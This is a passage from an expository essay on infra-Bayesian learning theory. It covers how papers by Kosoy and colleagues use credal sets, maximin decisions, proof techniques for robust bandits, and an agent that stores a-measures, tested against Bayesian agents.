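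The thesis has the longest treatment of imprecise probability, at about three of its more than 160 pages. Kosoy starts with the Ellsberg paradox. People usually value a bet on an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls more highly than a bet on an urn whose mix they don't know, whichever colour they bet on. No single prior can explain this, because the two colours' probabilities must add up to one. Suppose instead that the credal set for the unknown urn gives red a probability between 0.4 and 0.6. A ticket that pays $100 then has a worst-case expected value of $40 on either colour, compared with $50 for the known urn. Kosoy then defines credal sets and maximin, and explains why one may assume that the sets are closed and convex.

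Another of her examples takes only a little practice with credal sets to follow. There are three possible outcomes, and only the third pays 1. The distributions over them form a triangle, and each arm's credal set is the segment inside the triangle of a line through its centre. If the line is parallel to the side where the third outcome has probability 0, every distribution on it gives that outcome probability 1/3, so the arm guarantees 1/3. If the line passes through the corner where the third outcome is certain, its other end lies on that side, so the arm guarantees nothing. The agent rotates the line by choosing an arm, but has to learn the starting angle.

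Appel and Kosoy cover the same material in only a few lines. They call a credal set an "imprecise belief", define its expectation as a minimum, and refer readers to a general introduction to imprecise probability in one footnote. They also renamed imprecise bandits "robust bandits", perhaps because "robust" was already the usual word in reinforcement learning. Kosoy and Pathak devote one paragraph to the field and mention Ellsberg, Levi, Walley, and Gilboa and Schmeidler. They cite a short online introduction that David Dalrymple posted in July 2026 for examples of where ordinary probabilities are inadequate.

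The table lists what each paper uses from imprecise probability. The last column gives a rough count of each paper's references that are mainly about imprecise probability or closely related economics, excluding Kosoy's own papers.

| Paper | From imprecise probability | From elsewhere | References |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kosoy | Credal sets, lower previsions, maximin | Bandit algorithms, concentration inequalities, convex geometry | 3 of 22 |
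| Appel and Kosoy | Credal sets, lower expectations, maximin | Decision-estimation coefficient, prediction markets, covering numbers | 1 of 27 |
| *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* | Credal sets, lower expectations, maximin | Ellipsoids, convex duality, quadratic programming, NP-hardness | 6 of 81 |
| Aryal and colleagues | Credal sets, lower expectations, maximin | A-measures, Bayesian reinforcement learning, Newcomb-like problems | 3 of 14 |

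Counting references is a crude way to measure influence, since a single borrowed definition can matter more than many citations. But the main proofs don't seem to use any theorem from imprecise probability, apart from the elementary fact that adding averages and boundary points to a set of probability distributions leaves its lower expectations unchanged.

The three theory papers also do without a-measures. Their hypotheses are ordinary credal sets, and their agents learn without the update rule that was central to the 2020 work. This fits Kosoy's 2022 remark that good learning algorithms mattered more in practice than the update rule.

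### Where the proof tools come from

Kosoy built her algorithm on a standard principle of bandit theory, optimism in the face of uncertainty. The agent keeps a set of hypotheses that fit its observations. It finds the one with the highest guaranteed reward and repeatedly plays the arm that is best under that hypothesis. If the rewards meet the guarantee, the agent's regret is low. If they fall short, the average outcome must be one that the hypothesis rules out, and the agent can eventually discard that hypothesis and others like it.

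The proof has to show that the agent can't be disappointed too often. Each time the agent discards hypotheses, it cuts a slice off the set that remains. Kosoy shows that if a cut reduces the width of a D-dimensional convex set, measured outwards from the centre in some direction, to 1/(D + 1) of what it was, at most about 86% of the volume is left. After enough cuts, the volume is so small that, by John's ellipsoid theorem from convex geometry, the set must be very thin in at least one direction. Kosoy can then more or less ignore this direction and repeat the argument with one dimension fewer.

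The agent also has to know how far an average outcome may stray by chance, even though the environment can change the distribution in every round. Kosoy uses the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality for this because it allows each round to depend on earlier ones. A student would learn it in a course on probability or bandits, but might not hear of it at the SIPTA day in Munich.

Appel and Kosoy started from the decision-estimation coefficient, which Dylan Foster and colleagues had developed for ordinary reinforcement learning. Roughly, it measures how much regret an agent must accept in a round that teaches it little. In each round their algorithm first forecasts what every action would lead to, then chooses an action at random, with probabilities that keep this regret as low as possible. Over T rounds,

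$$\text{regret}\;\le\;2T\cdot\text{dec}_\varepsilon+\alpha+2T\delta$$

Here dec_ε is the paper's version of the coefficient, α is an upper limit on the total amount by which the forecasts overstate the rewards, and each of the two bounds on the forecasts' errors fails with probability at most δ. The number ε shrinks as the forecasts become more accurate relative to the number of rounds.

The forecasts come from a simulated betting market like the one in Kosoy's 2017 paper, with one bettor for each hypothesis. As before, the limit on what a true hypothesis's bettor can win also limits the forecasts' errors. With 1,000 hypotheses and δ = 0.01, the accumulated squared error relative to the true hypothesis stays below ln(200,000), or about 12.2, for any number of rounds. Appel and Kosoy credit the idea partly to the work on defensive forecasting that the 2017 paper also cites.

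Kosoy and Pathak's agent learns in the opposite direction from the thesis's agent. It starts with a small ellipsoid representing the expected outcomes it considers possible, and enlarges it when the data require. Starting small is also a form of optimism, because a smaller credal set has a higher lower expectation. In their first version, the agent plays one arm for a block of n rounds and enlarges the ellipsoid if the block's average outcome falls outside it.

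With a million rounds, the best block length is about 10,000 rounds, which gives 100 blocks. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, a block that fits the ellipsoid adds about √10,000, or 100, to the regret, so 100 such blocks add 10,000. A block that doesn't fit may add 10,000, but there are only a few of these because each one increases the ellipsoid's volume by at least a constant factor. The second version ends a block as soon as the outcomes clearly don't fit, which reduces the total regret to about 1,000.

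The agent must find each arm's worst case and choose the arm whose worst case is best. Kosoy and Pathak use convex duality to replace the inner minimum with a maximum, which leaves a single maximization. They then apply a theorem by Daniel Bienstock about quadratic problems with a fixed number of constraints. Specialists in imprecise probability would probably recognise the duality because they calculate lower expectations in a similar way, but optimization courses also teach it.

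GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, found the improvement in regret between the first and second versions, working from Kosoy and Pathak's notes. They proved the first bound and the hardness results mostly by themselves, with some help from GPT in finding literature, and guided AI models in drafting the appendix proofs. If this becomes common, contributors may need less skill with particular proof techniques. Somebody still has to choose the definitions and judge whether a theorem answers the right question, and a good understanding of credal sets matters more for that than the reference counts suggest.

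### Where credal sets change the learning problem

With credal sets, an agent with accurate forecasts can stay too optimistic indefinitely, which can't happen in ordinary learning theory. Appel and Kosoy give the example of a true hypothesis that guarantees an average reward of at least 0.7 from some arm. The arm's actual average reward is 0.8, but the agent keeps forecasting 0.9. The forecast agrees with the hypothesis, because 0.9 is at least 0.7, but the agent gets 0.1 less than it forecast, on average. Appel and Kosoy therefore add to the market another bettor, who makes money when the forecasts are too optimistic.

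They also need a measure of distance that depends on direction. Suppose one credal set allows a coin's probability of heads to be between 0.4 and 0.5, and another allows 0.3 to 0.6. The distance from the first set to the second is zero, because the second includes everything the first allows. The distance from the second to the first is 0.1 if one compares probabilities of heads (Appel and Kosoy use a different measure, the Hellinger distance). This asymmetry fits how evidence works here, since nothing the narrow hypothesis predicts could count against the broad one.

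Credal sets can also simplify a proof. With infinitely many hypotheses, the market would need infinitely many bettors. The usual remedy is to pick a finite number of hypotheses so that every hypothesis is close to one of them. Appel and Kosoy also "fatten" each chosen hypothesis so that it includes everything nearby. For example, the ten intervals from 0 to 0.1, 0.1 to 0.2 and so on cover every possible bias of a coin. Whatever the bias is, at least one of the ten hypotheses is exactly true.

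A reader who had spent some time drawing credal sets would find this easier to follow. But knowing the field well could also mislead someone who thinks of a credal set as a state of belief, because they would probably look for one in the agent's forecasts. The agent's hypotheses are sets, but the market's forecast for each action is a single distribution. Appel and Kosoy prove that such forecasts are already the hardest case for choosing actions, so they can restrict their general theory to these without losing anything.

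The most familiar credal sets, those defined by intervals, are also awkward for learning. Kosoy needs hypotheses that consist of equations, such as "the expected number of leisure trips is 0.6", whereas an interval is a pair of inequalities. If the agent observes only its reward, an equation can fix the mean reward exactly or leave it open, but can't restrict it to between 0.4 and 0.6. Kosoy partly gets around this by also letting equations constrain averages of powers of the reward.

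The restriction has a good reason. Kosoy constructs a family of problems in which the hypotheses come closer and closer to inequalities, each one given by a direction in a space with D dimensions. In the limit, every learner's regret on a typical problem grows at least as fast as

$$N^{(D-3)/(D-1)}$$

With 21 dimensions, this is N^0.9, which is close to learning nothing. The set of hypotheses looks simple and has few dimensions relative to what an agent could observe, so a reader who knew only the theory of lower expectations would have little reason to expect this.

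Similarly, *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* proves that the fast algorithm's setting becomes NP-hard if the outcomes form a simplex instead of a ball. A simplex, which is a triangle or its equivalent in another number of dimensions, is the shape formed by all the distributions over a finite set of outcomes. Introductory courses in imprecise probability start with finite sets of outcomes because calculations with a few outcomes are easy. With many outcomes and a continuum of arms, even finding the best arm under a known hypothesis is hard. Kosoy and Pathak also show that in some problems, finding that arm is easy but learning remains hard.

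### An agent that stores a-measures

Aryal and colleagues had to fit an infradistribution into a computer's memory. In general it is an infinite set of a-measures, but most of them never affect a decision. The table shows four a-measures for a single outcome with payoff x, where the lowest value is the one that counts:

| A-measure | x = 0.2 | x = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 2x | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| 0.5x + 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
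| 1.25x + 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.25 |
| 0.5x + 0.7 | 0.8 | 1.1 |

The last a-measure is always 0.2 above the second, so it never determines the minimum. The third is the average of the first two, so it can't be below both of them. The program would therefore store only the first two. It can update them without the others, because the average of two a-measures is still on the line between them after the update.

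The program can combine stored beliefs in two ways. A classical mixture averages them with weights, as a Bayesian would. A Knightian mixture keeps them separate and unweighted, and the agent uses whichever gives the lowest value. When the team gave the agent a single a-measure, its choices in four bandit problems exactly matched those of an ordinary Bayesian agent.

The team's first worst-case comparison has two arms. The first pays 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8, and an unknown mechanism resets both probabilities every round. The infra-Bayesian agent always plays the second arm, which guarantees an average of at least 0.4. Each Bayesian agent in the comparison has a prior that puts all its weight on one corner of the allowed region, and some of these priors lead the agent to play the first arm.

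The team measures regret against the better arm in the actual environment. If the arms' probabilities are 0.7 and 0.4, the infra-Bayesian agent plays the second arm and loses 0.3 per round. If the probabilities are 0.3 and 0.8, a Bayesian agent that plays the first arm loses 0.5 per round. Kosoy's measure uses a benchmark of 0.4 instead, so the second arm has a worst-case regret of 0 and the first has 0.1 per round.

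This advantage depends on which agents are chosen for comparison. As the team acknowledges, a Bayesian with a uniform prior over the allowed region would also play the second arm, since its average probability is 0.6 and the first arm's is 0.5. The experiment shows that a maximin agent's choice depends only on the intervals, while a Bayesian also needs a prior, which might mislead it. The agents don't learn during the experiment, and a reader could predict its result after an hour's study of credal sets.

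In a second experiment, the agent can learn which of two arms pays better. One pays 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3. In a risky world, the better-paying arm also has a small chance of costing 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent has an ordinary prior over which arm pays better, and Knightian uncertainty about whether the world is safe or risky. The Bayesian agent gives the risky world a definite prior probability, and in the rows below it always picks the arm that looks best.

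| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 0.04 | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior 99% | 0.04 | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior 1% | 0.65 | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0 | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior 1% | 0.015 | 0.4 |

When most worlds are risky, the infra-Bayesian agent does as well as a Bayesian agent with the right prior and far better than one with a very wrong prior. Exploring more with Thompson sampling barely helps the Bayesian agent with the wrong prior, whose median regret is still 595.2. When most worlds are safe, the infra-Bayesian agent's median regret is about 100 times the Bayesian agent's. Each choice of the worse arm in a safe world adds 0.4 to regret, so a regret of 39.6 amounts to choosing it 99 times.

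The team states that infra-Bayesianism is "not merely a direct application of credal sets", because an a-measure also has a constant. This is true of the theory and the program, but most of the experiments don't depend on the constant. The test against the ordinary Bayesian agent uses a single a-measure, and in the first worst-case comparison, an interval of probabilities for each arm is enough.

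The team also tested Newcomb's problem, with 1 in the open box and 10 or nothing in the closed one. The agent knows the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it has nothing to update. If the predictor is right with probability a, taking only the closed box has an expected value of 10a and taking both has an expected value of 11 − 10a. Taking only the closed box is better when the accuracy is above 55%, and the agent did so. Comparing the expected values of whole policies gives this answer without credal sets or a-measures.

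In the remaining experiment, with risky worlds, the agent both learns and has Knightian uncertainty, so the scales and constants could affect its choices. Measuring how much they matter would require running the same problem with an agent that keeps a credal set and conditions each distribution separately, but the team compared its agent only with Bayesian ones. The paper therefore shows that a program can carry out the infra-Bayesian update, but not that the update improves on the standard rule in imprecise probability.

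The fourteen team members and their mentor, Paul Rapoport, don't seem to have published anything about how they learned the theory. They cite Gelb's course and the 2020 posts for infra-Bayesianism itself, but the citations don't show who read what, or in which order. To build the agent, somebody on the team had to understand lower expectations, the update rule and which a-measures are safe to discard. Gelb's course covers lower expectations, and the 2020 posts cover the rest.
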